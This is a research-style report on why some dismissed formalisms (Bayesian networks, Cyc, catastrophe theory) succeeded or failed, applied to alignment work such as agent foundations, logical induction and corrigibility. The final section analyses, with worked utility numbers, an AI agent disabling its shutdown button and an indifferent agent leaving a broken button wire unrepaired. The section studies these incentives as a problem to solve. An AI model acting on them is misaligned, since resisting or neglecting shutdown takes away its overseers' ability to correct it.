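Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than two possible hypotheses, this almost never holds. Suppose an aircraft's speed and size are independent clues once its type is known. If an observer knows only that it is not a particular airliner, a high speed suggests a fighter and therefore a small fuselage, so the clues are no longer independent. Certainty factors thus relied on stronger independence assumptions than the model they were meant to improve on, and these were harder to see.

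Adams soon pointed out some problems with the original definition of certainty factors, in a 1976 paper later reprinted as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Certainty factors still became the standard method in rule-based programs. Their creators could point out that MYCIN performed as well as experts, but good results on one task did not show that the underlying mathematics was sound.

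### How a graph reduces the count

The solution begins with conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. A call from Watson makes a call from Mrs Gibbons more likely, because both react to the alarm. But if Holmes already knows whether the alarm is sounding, Watson's call gives him no further reason to expect hers.

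A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, records this kind of knowledge as a graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second may depend directly on the first. The arrows never form a cycle. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. In the alarm network, burglary and earthquake are the parents of alarm, and alarm is the only parent of each phone call.

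The next step is to split the joint distribution into small pieces. The chain rule of probability holds for any variables in any order:

P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · ... · P(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁).

The bar means "given". Now list the variables so that parents come before their children. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything else that comes before it, so we can delete all the other earlier variables from its term. With b for burglary, e for earthquake, a for alarm, w for Watson's call and g for Mrs Gibbons's, the result is

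P(b, e, a, w, g) = P(b) · P(e) · P(a | b, e) · P(w | a) · P(g | a).

Burglary and earthquake need one number each. The alarm needs four, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake. Each call needs two, one for when the alarm is sounding and one for when it is not. The total is 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10, and these 10 numbers determine all 31 in the full table.

In general, a yes-or-no variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ numbers. If none of 20 variables has more than three parents, each needs at most 8, so the network needs at most 160. (The true maximum is 143, because the first variable in the list cannot have any parents, the second can have only one, and the third only two.)

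| Network | Full table | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm, 5 variables | 31 | 10 |
| Burglar alarm with radio report, 6 variables | 63 | 12 |
| Charniak's larger example, 10 variables | 1,023 | 21 |
| 20 variables, at most three parents each | 1,048,575 | at most 160 |
| 40 variables, at most three parents each | about 1.1 trillion | at most 320 |

The theorem does not show that real problems have so few direct connections. If every variable depended directly on all the earlier ones, the network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, so using it would save nothing. The counting objection is correct for this worst case, but it was a mistake to treat that case as the usual one.

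Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, argued that people hesitate to put a number on a probability but can easily say whether one thing affects another. He also had a way to reduce the number of probabilities needed for a variable with many parents. Charniak illustrates it with fever, which a cold causes with probability 0.8, pneumonia with 0.98 and chicken pox with 0.4. A full table for three causes needs eight numbers, but these three are enough if each cause acts separately. A patient with a cold and chicken pox has no fever only if both fail to cause it, so the chance of fever is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

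### Passing messages

A compact network is of little use if answering a question requires rebuilding the full table. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl rejected the "myth" that a respectable model of inexact reasoning has to distort or ignore some of the laws of probability. He gave an exact method for tree-shaped networks, with each node exchanging short lists of numbers with its neighbours. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, by Kim and Pearl, then extended the method to networks where an effect can have several causes.

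The alarm network is simple enough to work through by hand. Heckerman's review gives a burglary a probability of 0.0001. After both neighbours have called, the calculation has four steps:

1. Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm is sounding and 0.4 if it is not, so his node's message to the alarm node is (0.8, 0.4). Mrs Gibbons's is (0.4, 0.04).
2. Multiplying the messages at the alarm node gives (0.32, 0.016).
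3. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a burglary and about 0.01 if there is not. Averaging the two numbers from step 2 with these weights gives the message to the burglary node, (0.305, 0.0191).
4. Multiplying by the starting probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.9999, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives a burglary a probability of about 0.0016.

The calls have multiplied the odds of a burglary by 16. The certainty factor of 0.94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 17, so the two methods nearly agree here.

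They disagree once Holmes knows there has been an earthquake. In Heckerman's numbers, the alarm then sounds with probability 0.2 even without a burglar. The message in step 3 becomes (0.308, 0.077), and the probability of a burglary drops from 0.0016 to 0.0004, which is about four times its starting value. With certainty factors, the earthquake and the calls together would multiply the odds by about 80.

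Pearl also had to stop neighbouring nodes from raising each other's probabilities forever, since a likely burglary makes phone calls more likely, and likely phone calls make a burglary more likely. He did this by leaving out of each message whatever had come from the node receiving it, so that each piece of evidence crosses the network once.

This works only if there is at most one path between any two nodes. With two paths, the same evidence can arrive twice and be counted as two pieces. In *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988), Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter dealt with this by adding connections and grouping nodes into clusters, so that messages could pass between the clusters as if along a tree. They were working on an application in electromyography, the measurement of electrical activity in muscles, and set out to rebut the view that exact probabilistic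 methods were computationally infeasible. In the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter* (1988), one statistician called their work "an important and positive step" towards programs that could genuinely handle probabilities. Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which Charniak considers the best summary of the approach, came out the same year.

### Where the numbers come from

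A network with 160 numbers still needs somebody to supply them, and the factorization theorem does not answer McCarthy and Hayes's objection that this information was not ordinarily available.

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, blamed the objection on defining probability as a frequency. Under that definition, a doctor can estimate the chance that a patient has an infection only from earlier patients with the same combination of symptoms, and there may be none. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of belief given the evidence. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which way, can assign a six a probability of 1/6 and revise it after seeing some throws. He concluded that certainty factors, fuzzy logic and the other new theories of uncertainty were at best unnecessary.

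This makes numbers available, but they might be bad. Charniak admitted that the numbers in all his examples were made up and wrote that "there is really nothing wrong with making up numbers". As evidence, he cited a 1989 study in which Spiegelhalter and two colleagues compared doctors' estimates for a network with data collected afterwards. The estimates were fairly close, although the doctors were too quick to call things impossible. Charniak added that a network with few numbers cannot fit every possible set of test cases, so bad numbers will show up as wrong answers.

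Heckerman's PATHFINDER, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, was a harder test, with 60 diseases and more than 130 observable features. According to Charniak, its Bayesian network did better than certainty factors and simpler probabilistic models, and reached the level of human experts. So the answer to McCarthy and Hayes was partly empirical. The theorem reduced the problem to questions doctors could answer, and the tests suggested that their answers were good enough.

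Many AI researchers were slow to accept probability. According to Parsons, people who thought it adequate met a "somewhat frosty reception", and a group who felt it was not getting a fair hearing held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985. But some of the people with most reason to resist were persuaded. The first page of Pearl's 1986 article names Patrick Hayes, evidently the co-author of the 1969 objection, as the person who recommended it to the journal. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which argues for replacing them.

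### What remained true

The worry about computation was partly right. In a 1987 report, published as an article in 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, no exact algorithm can be fast on every network.

Exact inference in a probabilistic network is NP-hard because a network can represent any logical formula. Each variable in the formula becomes a node that is true with probability one half, and other nodes calculate whether the whole formula is true. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

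Cooper's result covers networks in general, and *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network, such as trees, are much easier. Grouping nodes into clusters helps less when the connections are dense, because the clusters grow large, and a cluster of just ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 possible values. In 1991, Charniak reported that some networks with only tens of nodes took too long to solve, while others with thousands were manageable. Researchers often settled for estimates from random sampling.

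Bayesian networks did not resolve the difficulty with quantifiers either. A standard network has a fixed list of variables and cannot directly express a statement about every patient or every alarm. Charniak's program for understanding stories got around this by building a new network for each story.

### Twenty years, without a wait for hardware

Pearl published his method for trees 13 years after McCarthy and Hayes's objection, and Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method for general networks followed six years later. Neural networks needed a training method and then 26 years of progress in data and hardware before computer vision researchers adopted them. The main obstacle to using probability was a specific claim about how many numbers and calculations it required. Pearl and others could work on that problem with pencil and paper, and the computers of the 1980s could run the resulting methods.

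But the mathematics was available long before anyone in AI used it. The chain rule is elementary, and Heckerman's review lists several people who developed the network representation independently, including Sewall Wright in 1921, I. J. Good in 1961 and W. F. Rousseau in 1968. Wright, a geneticist, drew arrows from causes to effects and used them to calculate how much each cause contributed to a correlation, a method called path analysis. His diagrams lacked Pearl's algorithm for updating beliefs, but they were 48 years old when McCarthy and Hayes wrote. The invention of Bayesian networks therefore looks partly "postmature", in Zuckerman and Lederberg's sense of a discovery that scientists could have made earlier.

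A careful reader in 1969 could, to some extent, have seen that the obstacle might give way. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 applies when nothing is known about which variables are independent, whereas idiot Bayes assumes a great deal of independence and needs very few numbers. Anyone comparing the two could have asked whether a model could assume enough independence to be practical but not so much as to be false. That would have been a good reason to keep working on probability, though it would not have helped predict that the work would take 20 years.

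This case counts against the strong form of premise 2, as the history of neural networks did. But it is a single case, and it is well known because the idea succeeded, so it does not show how often similar obstacles are overcome.

### After the vindication

Graphical models did not dominate AI permanently. Speech recognition relied for decades on hidden Markov models, which are chain-shaped graphical models, until neural networks displaced them in the 2010s. The leading AI systems are now neural networks that learn from data without anyone drawing a graph of what depends on what. Graphical models are still used where people need to state their assumptions, as in genetics and medical studies of cause and effect. The conference that began in 1985 also continues, and ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* page links to proceedings for every year through 2025.

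A funder who backed Pearl in 1982 would still have made a good decision, because the objection was answered and useful programs followed within a decade. Whether a formalism deserves more work is a separate question from whether it will be the main approach 40 years later, and the first question matters more when time is short.

### Alignment objections of this kind

Critics may object that an alignment formalism needs something nobody can provide. If that need comes from the most general version of the problem, the objection resembles the one to probability, and a theorem or algorithm might show that realistic cases need much less.

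The old complaint that assistance games were intractable fits this description fairly well. Exact planning is probably intractable for large problems, but an approximate method worked well enough for the Minecraft assistant. As with Bayesian networks, the general problem stayed hard while a useful case became manageable. Formalisms that describe agents with unlimited computing power face a similar objection. A proof that a limited agent can come close enough to the ideal could answer it.

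A theorem could answer only part of Carey's objection that designers cannot count on an error-free model of human reward. It might show that small errors do little harm, which would reduce what the designers have to get right. But no theorem can guarantee that the errors in a particular robot will be small. Their size depends on the designers and on how well they can test their work, much as the usefulness of a medical network depended on the doctors' estimates.

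Mathematics is least likely to help when the objection is that companies build a different kind of system from the one the formalism describes. If a formalism describes agents with explicit, readable goals, better theorems about those agents would not make much difference until its defenders had evidence about neural networks, such as a reliable way to find the goals inside them.

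## Dismissed ideas that did not return

The main objection to the argument for waiting is that its best-known cases, including neural networks and Bayesian networks, are well known because they succeeded. Bayes' rule makes this objection precise.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Let S mean that an idea eventually succeeds and D that experts dismissed it early. Stories of vindication are about P(D | S), the share of successful ideas that experts had dismissed. Someone judging a dismissed idea needs P(S | D), the share of dismissed ideas that succeed. Bayes' rule connects them:

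P(S | D) = P(D | S) · P(S) / P(D).

If success is rare and dismissal is common, P(D | S) can be high while P(S | D) is tiny. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point:

| | Later succeeded | Never succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 60 | 7,920 | 7,980 |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 40 | 1,980 | 2,020 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Here experts dismissed 60% of the ideas that later succeeded, yet only about 1 in 133 dismissed ideas succeeded. Someone who collects stories of vindication sees the 60 dismissed ideas that succeeded but not the 7,920 that didn't.

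In this example, dismissal is slight evidence against an idea. Experts dismissed 80% of the failures but only 60% of the successes, so learning that an idea was dismissed lowers its estimated chance of success from 1% to 0.75%. Dismissal would be evidence for an idea only if experts dismissed good ideas more often than bad ones, and even the strong form of premise 2 does not include that claim.

*'Sleeping beauty' papers slumber for decades* (Cressey, 2015) reports that Filippo Radicchi, who helped devise the beauty coefficient, warned scientists not to hope too much that their own forgotten papers were sleeping beauties. He guessed that a paper with no citations after ten years would never get any. That guess would have been right about 90% of the time in the 1980 data of Glänzel and colleagues.

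The three failed ideas below are also famous, so they cannot be used to estimate a base rate. They are useful because their defenders gave reasons for continuing, and later events tested some of those reasons.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began entering common sense into a computer by hand, using a formal language to state facts such as "You have to be awake to eat". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that, because AI programs lacked such knowledge, they broke down in situations their builders had not foreseen and took too much work to extend. They expected a large store of knowledge to be easier to add to, because a person could copy and edit a similar entry, and the program could do some of the editing by analogy. They planned to build it "over the coming decade".

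Sceptics said from the start that Cyc would not work, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the few outsiders to test it. In 1994 he found that it contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Pratt thought AI researchers should work on better reasoning instead of adding more facts. Lenat attributed that approach to physics envy, a wish for one elegant equation of thought.

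In a later article, also titled *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled starting the project "knowing we had little chance of success". The team had planned to enter a million axioms by hand, which would be enough for Cyc to gather further knowledge from the mid-1990s by processing ordinary language and by machine learning. By 1995 the team had entered about a million axioms, which took a person-century of work. But Cyc was still only "moving toward the transition point", and Lenat now had very high hopes for the next ten years.

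By 2002 Cyc had 1.5 million assertions and had cost $60 million. The next step was a free version meant to learn from conversations with the public. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described commercial projects such as helping a hospital find patients for clinical studies. Liu's essay *Cyc*, written as an obituary for the project, puts the total at 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

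A defender could have asked for more time at every stage, at first because the store of knowledge was too small, in 1995 because the language tools were not ready, and in 2002 because the public had not yet had a chance to teach the system.

Some of the work on Cyc survived. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale, representing context and organizing hierarchies. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) infers that customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for it for 30 years, though outsiders could not tell what they used it for. He also reports that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and got their real-world knowledge from almost any other source.

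Language models have since removed much of the original reason for Cyc. Lenat argued that statistics could not determine who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Models trained on text now handle such sentences without hand-written axioms. Cyc is close to dead, in this report's sense, as a route to a machine that learns for itself, because its builders supplied what they had said it needed, the predicted learning did not follow, and another method achieved much of what Cyc was meant to do.

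### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Cyc's first sponsor was a consortium that American companies had formed in 1982 because they feared Japanese competition. That year, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for AI around logic programming. A logic program is a set of logical statements from which the computer deduces answers. Many deductions can run at once, so the engineers designed machines with many processors. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, from 1982 to 1992.

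According to a June 1992 New York Times story reprinted in San José State University's account of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, remarked that critics had called it reckless ten years earlier and were now complaining that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

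The engineers did build the machines, and the IPSJ Computer Museum records five models, including one with 512 processors. Shapiro (1992), a supporter of the approach who evaluated the project as it ended, concluded that it had met its technological goals. Its applications showed that logic programming was practical but not, as supporters had hoped, that it was clearly superior. Shapiro partly blamed the short time left for writing applications, but he thought it mattered more that the project had developed them in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to the people who needed them. He proposed giving the software to groups with real uses for it. He was asking for more time, but in a way that could be tested, because outside groups could then show whether the software was useful to them.

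Other defences were harder to test. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, wrote that the plan was "as relevant today as it was in 1982". Decades later, Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* suggested that the project may have failed because it was "too far ahead of its time", since processors with hundreds of cores are now indispensable. But AI developers use those processors mainly for neural networks, not logic programs. The hardware lottery is also a weak explanation, because the project had machines built for its own approach.

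The project's surviving results were mostly engineering. Tokyo Weekender reports that the project produced 382 patents and 100 free software packages, and that one committee credited it with a large advance in parallel processing.

### Catastrophe theory outside mathematics

Catastrophe theory classifies the ways in which a gradual change in conditions can produce a sudden jump. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s. In its best-known model, the cusp, a system's state x settles at a low point of the curve

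V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax,

while a and b change slowly. The curve is level where x³ − bx − a = 0. Suppose b is 3. When a is between −2 and 2, the curve has two valleys, and a system that starts in the left one stays there. When a reaches 2, the left valley disappears at x = −1 and the state jumps to x = 2. If a then falls again, the state does not jump back until a reaches −2. If b is zero or negative, there is only one valley and the state never jumps.

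Thom's theorem is that, under certain general conditions, systems with up to four slowly changing quantities can have only seven basic types of catastrophe, or sudden change. This suggested that researchers could study sudden changes without knowing the detailed laws behind them. They applied the theory to stock market crashes, prison riots and the growth of cities. According to the National Academies, some enthusiasts thought they would eventually be able to predict the exact moment of the next crash or civil war.

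The main criticism came in 1977 and 1978. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, argued that many of the models only restated that sudden changes happen. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes one of their targets, the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman's model of the 1972 riots at Gartree Prison. The model measured "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Rosser, who is otherwise sympathetic to the theory, finds most of the criticism of this model valid.

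The critics also objected that the theorem requires a function like V, which the system always moves to reduce. Energy is such a function for a bending beam, but it is much harder to show that a prison or a stock market has one.

At first, defenders could argue that nobody had a good statistical method for fitting catastrophe theory models to data. Cobb published one in 1978 and 1981, but few economists used it. Rosser cites a 1986 study of American inflation and unemployment as one of the few attempts to do so. By 2003, nearly 30 years after Zeeman's stock market model, hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned catastrophe theory for a decade.

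Rosser argues that the rejection went too far. Mathematicians never gave up the theory, and a 1986 model of Great Lakes trout applied it to the problem of keeping catches high without collapsing the population. Other researchers use the same mathematics without the name, perhaps to avoid its reputation, so a search for the name would miss some of this work. Of the three failures, this one most resembles an alignment formalism, because the theorem was correct and the dispute was about where it applied.

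### The Mendel syndrome

Van Raan reports that, when he evaluates research, scientists quite often claim that one of their papers will go unnoticed for a while because it is ahead of its time. He calls this the "Mendel syndrome". He estimates that even looser criteria than his own would yield only 100 to 1,000 sleeping beauties a year among about a million papers, so before any other evidence, such a claim has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true.

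The claim that an idea is ahead of its time is also hard to refute. It predicts neglect, but bad work gets neglected too, so more years of neglect don't confirm it. If rejection also counts as a sign of being early, no reaction from other scientists could count against the idea.

Mendel had a better case than most people who compare their neglected ideas to his. He reported numerical ratios among the offspring of crossed peas, which anyone with a garden could have checked. But his paper was less neglected than people usually say, since a few writers on plant hybrids cited it before 1900. Some historians also read it as a study of hybrids and doubt that Mendel was proposing the general theory of heredity that geneticists later found in it. If they are right, part of the 34-year delay was the time biologists took to ask a question that the paper could help answer.

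Some evidence also counted against a general law. Mendel could not reproduce his results in hawkweeds. He did not know that they usually make seeds without fertilization.

### What would make the plea testable

Someone who defends an idea as ahead of its time needs to say what is missing, clearly enough that outsiders could recognize it when it arrives, and predict what will happen afterwards and by when. In 1971, a defender of neural networks could have said that, with a way to train hidden layers, networks would learn tasks that single-layer ones could not. That had happened by 1986.

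Lenat's plan for Cyc also passes this test. He said Cyc needed a million axioms and predicted that it would begin to learn from text in the mid-1990s. Cyc got the axioms, but the predicted learning did not follow.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a failure should matter. Suppose Cyc's approach had a 10% chance of being sound in 1984, and that a sound approach had an 80% chance of meeting the first deadline while an unsound one had almost none. Missing the deadline lowers the chance that the approach is sound to about 2%, and missing a second such deadline lowers it to less than 0.5%. A defender can avoid this conclusion only by claiming that a sound approach was as likely to miss the deadlines as an unsound one, which would mean the deadlines were never real predictions.

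### Can anyone pick out the exceptions?

Advocates of waiting can reply that nobody has to judge an idea by the base rate alone. Among the 7,980 dismissed ideas in the invented table, if half of the eventual successes but only 5% of the failures had some distinguishing mark, then 30 successes and 396 failures would have it. An idea with the mark would have a 7% chance of eventual success instead of 0.75%. A second mark of the same strength would raise the chance to about 43%. The 43% figure assumes that the marks are independent among both successes and failures, the same assumption that caused problems for certainty factors.

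The reply is valid, but it needs marks of roughly that strength. The cases in this report allow a rough comparison:

| Programme | Early demonstration | Named obstacle | What happened once it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Recognized simple images | No way to train hidden layers | Researchers used them on many problems within a few years |
| Probabilistic graphical models | Exact reasoning on tree-shaped networks | Too many numbers and calculations | Programs matched human experts |
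| Cyc | Prototypes that found errors in databases | Too few axioms | Few outside users and no sign of the promised learning |
| Fifth Generation | Working parallel machines | No suitable hardware | Practical programs, but no clear superiority |
| Catastrophe theory | Applications in physics and engineering | No method for fitting models to data | Few statistical studies in economics |

Early demonstrations and named obstacles do little to distinguish the successes from the failures, because all five programmes had both. Continued results are not much more informative, because the failures produced them too. Lenat reported in 1995 that his team had solved several technical problems, for example by giving assertions explicit contexts, and economists published new catastrophe models for years after the critique.

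The last column separates them better, especially when the people getting results had no stake in the idea. Shortliffe gave up his own method in favour of belief networks, whereas few researchers outside the Cyc project used Cyc. But this evidence appears only after the obstacle is gone, so it cannot help someone decide whether to wait until then. It can also be ambiguous for years. In 1996 a defender of Cyc could have said that neural networks still had not beaten the best rivals in computer vision, ten years after getting their training method. Five famous cases, compared in hindsight, are also too few to measure how strong any mark is.

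Advocates of waiting can also argue that a few very large successes make up for many failures. Lenat took this view. His obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023), quotes him as saying that anyone who gets "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" should take it. For a $200 million project to be worth its cost on average, success has to be worth at least $2 billion if the chance is 10%, or at least $10 billion if it is 2%. A machine that could learn whatever people know would have been worth far more, so starting Cyc may have been a good bet even though it failed.

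Continuing it was a separate decision. The case for each extension depends on the remaining cost and the current chance of success. If two missed deadlines have reduced that chance to less than 0.5%, success has to be worth more than 200 times the remaining cost to justify an extension.

A funder also needs to back many such ideas before the rare successes can be expected to make up for the failures. If each idea has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 94% for a funder who backs three and still 36% for one who backs 50.

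## Alignment formalisms that were written off or taken up late

Premise 3 is that alignment formalisms resemble the ideas that scientists recognized late, so testing it requires cases from alignment. Agent foundations is the most disputed case. Its critics have given several reasons for writing it off, some of which conflict.

### The verdicts on agent foundations

The harshest-sounding verdict is on the engineering-heavy programme that replaced agent foundations as MIRI's main focus, not on agent foundations itself. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, wrote that this research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by Soares's successor Malo Bourgon, repeats the statement.

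Yudkowsky came closer to judging the formal work in a written conversation from September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that, as far as he knew, corrigibility was "still resisting all attempts at solution". He also rejected computer scientist Steve Omohundro's proposal for hardware that would run an AI program only after checking a proof that the program obeys stated safety limits. Omohundro's example was a robot butler that provably never leaves the premises. Yudkowsky replied that people can prove error bounds on the arithmetic inside a neural network, but that rounding errors were never the danger and such theorems have no bearing on what the network is trying to do. More time would not remove this objection, because it is about the gap between theorems and real systems.

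MIRI later came to doubt that there was enough time. Bourgon dates its change of strategy to 2023 and reports that most of its researchers took part in a poll that autumn, with a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Two months later, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had founded the team, doubted that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

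MIRI's decision to stop funding its agent foundations team was a judgement about where to put effort, and MIRI praised the team's research when it announced the decision in 2024. An employee writing in a personal capacity in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* called the team "a slam dunk at the time". One reader of the 2024 announcement asked why an organization seeking a pause in AI development would stop paying for the research that a pause is supposed to allow. Someone from MIRI's side, who still thought it good that the research existed, replied that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves.

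Abram Demski, a member of the team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) being out of a job for more than a month and without new funding, but getting back to research anyway.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* gives a different reason for leaving agent foundations. It describes a trade-off in which researchers who assume more about future AI systems can prove or measure more, but their results are worthless if the assumptions are false. Older agent foundations work assumed little beyond an agent that maximizes expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The essay recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks and studying how they learn.

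One commenter answered that human values must also survive whatever comes after neural networks, since an aligned network might build a successor of a different kind. This is a fair point about the eventual goal, but it does not make the general problem easier to solve now.

The essay bases its verdict partly on MIRI having partially abandoned agent foundations for lack of progress. MIRI later explained the team's departure in terms of the time available, so the two are not independent evidence that the theory was wrong. Yudkowsky's objection also differs from the essay's. He doubted that theorems about neural networks would reach the properties that matter for safety, while the essay expresses doubt that anyone can reach those properties without assuming neural networks. Both could be right, but neither objection supports the other's alternative.

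Another criticism is that the researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress. In physics, an experiment can show that an elegant theory is wrong. Altair wrote *My research agenda in agent foundations* after about a year of work that began in early 2022, and expected even incremental results to take years. Altair hoped to have material for a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, by the end of the sixth. One reader asked whether feedback could come sooner, and another warned against rushing, pointing out that Einstein had worked on his puzzle about light for ten years. But people tell that story because Einstein succeeded, and in the seventh year it would not have helped anyone recognize that he would.

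Defenders of agent foundations say it is too early to write the field off. They argue mainly that forecasts of advanced AI are uncertain, that methods adequate for roughly human-level systems may fail for much more capable ones, and that mathematicians who can do this work would not necessarily be good at machine learning experiments. The last argument matters because it implies that continuing the work would take fewer capable researchers away from experiments. Defenders also argue that machine learning researchers are now studying problems that foundational work identified years earlier. When sceptics asked for examples, defenders cited Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines optimize it. The sceptics replied that the early work on this had been conceptual and owed little to mathematics.

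A better example is the quantilizer, which the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed and Yudkowsky listed among the useful ideas to come out of MIRI. A quantilizer ranks the actions people normally take by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, instead of always taking the best one. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it normally would be, so if ordinary actions cause a disaster 1 time in 10,000, the quantilizer causes one at most 1 time in 1,000. This small theorem has a clear use, but it requires a trusted set of ordinary actions, and the protection weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective.

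*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* responds to the argument that too little time remains for slow theoretical work. It suggests that AI systems could finish lines of theory that people have only begun, so partial progress would be worth having even if human researchers alone would need decades to finish.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which no real reasoner does. Someone can understand the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a particular large number is prime. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

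*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction by comparing it to a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that day. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time (roughly, efficient) trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

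Suppose the algorithm prices a statement and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of them is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. If the algorithm kept making this mistake on new statements, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

The same reasoning leads to useful guesses about statements the algorithm cannot yet check. Consider a long series of claims that some very distant digit of π is 7. If the digits look random to every efficient trader, the price has to settle near 10 cents, because at 15 cents a trader who kept selling would make an average of 5 cents a share.

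Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so a market that paid out only on proof would never settle bets on them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with basic logic and with what has been proved so far. The prices of a statement and its negation therefore still add up to $1, even if neither is ever proved.

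The paper gave a single criterion and proved that many desirable properties follow from it, including accurate beliefs about the algorithm's own current beliefs, but it left practical use open. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so an algorithm could misprice a million pairs of statements as in the example above, lose $200,000, and still satisfy it. The guarantees are about the long run, with no general deadline for good predictions. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use.

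Later researchers have built on logical induction or proposed rivals to it. The 2024 paper calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and offers another way to bet on unprovable statements. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer use a similar idea to define rational choice for agents that cannot work out all the consequences of their options. This work is evidence that the mathematics is fruitful, but it is also theoretical, so it would not yet refute a critic who said in 2016 that logical induction would not help anyone train a safe AI system.

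### Corrigibility

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no reason to interfere with the button beforehand. Their main candidate was a correction to the agent's utility that makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

Suppose completing its task is worth 10 utility to an agent, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If disabling it lowers utility by 1, disabling it is worth 9, so an ordinary utility maximizer disables it. If the agent gets an extra 10 utility whenever the button shuts it down, leaving the button alone is worth 10, and the agent no longer has a reason to disable it.

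The correction also leaves the agent with no incentive to maintain the button. Suppose the wire to the button is broken and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent gets 10 for completing its task if it leaves the wire broken, but if it repairs the wire, it gets 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. So it leaves the wire broken. An indifferent agent doesn't resist the button being pressed, but it also won't give up any utility to build a button into the machines it creates.

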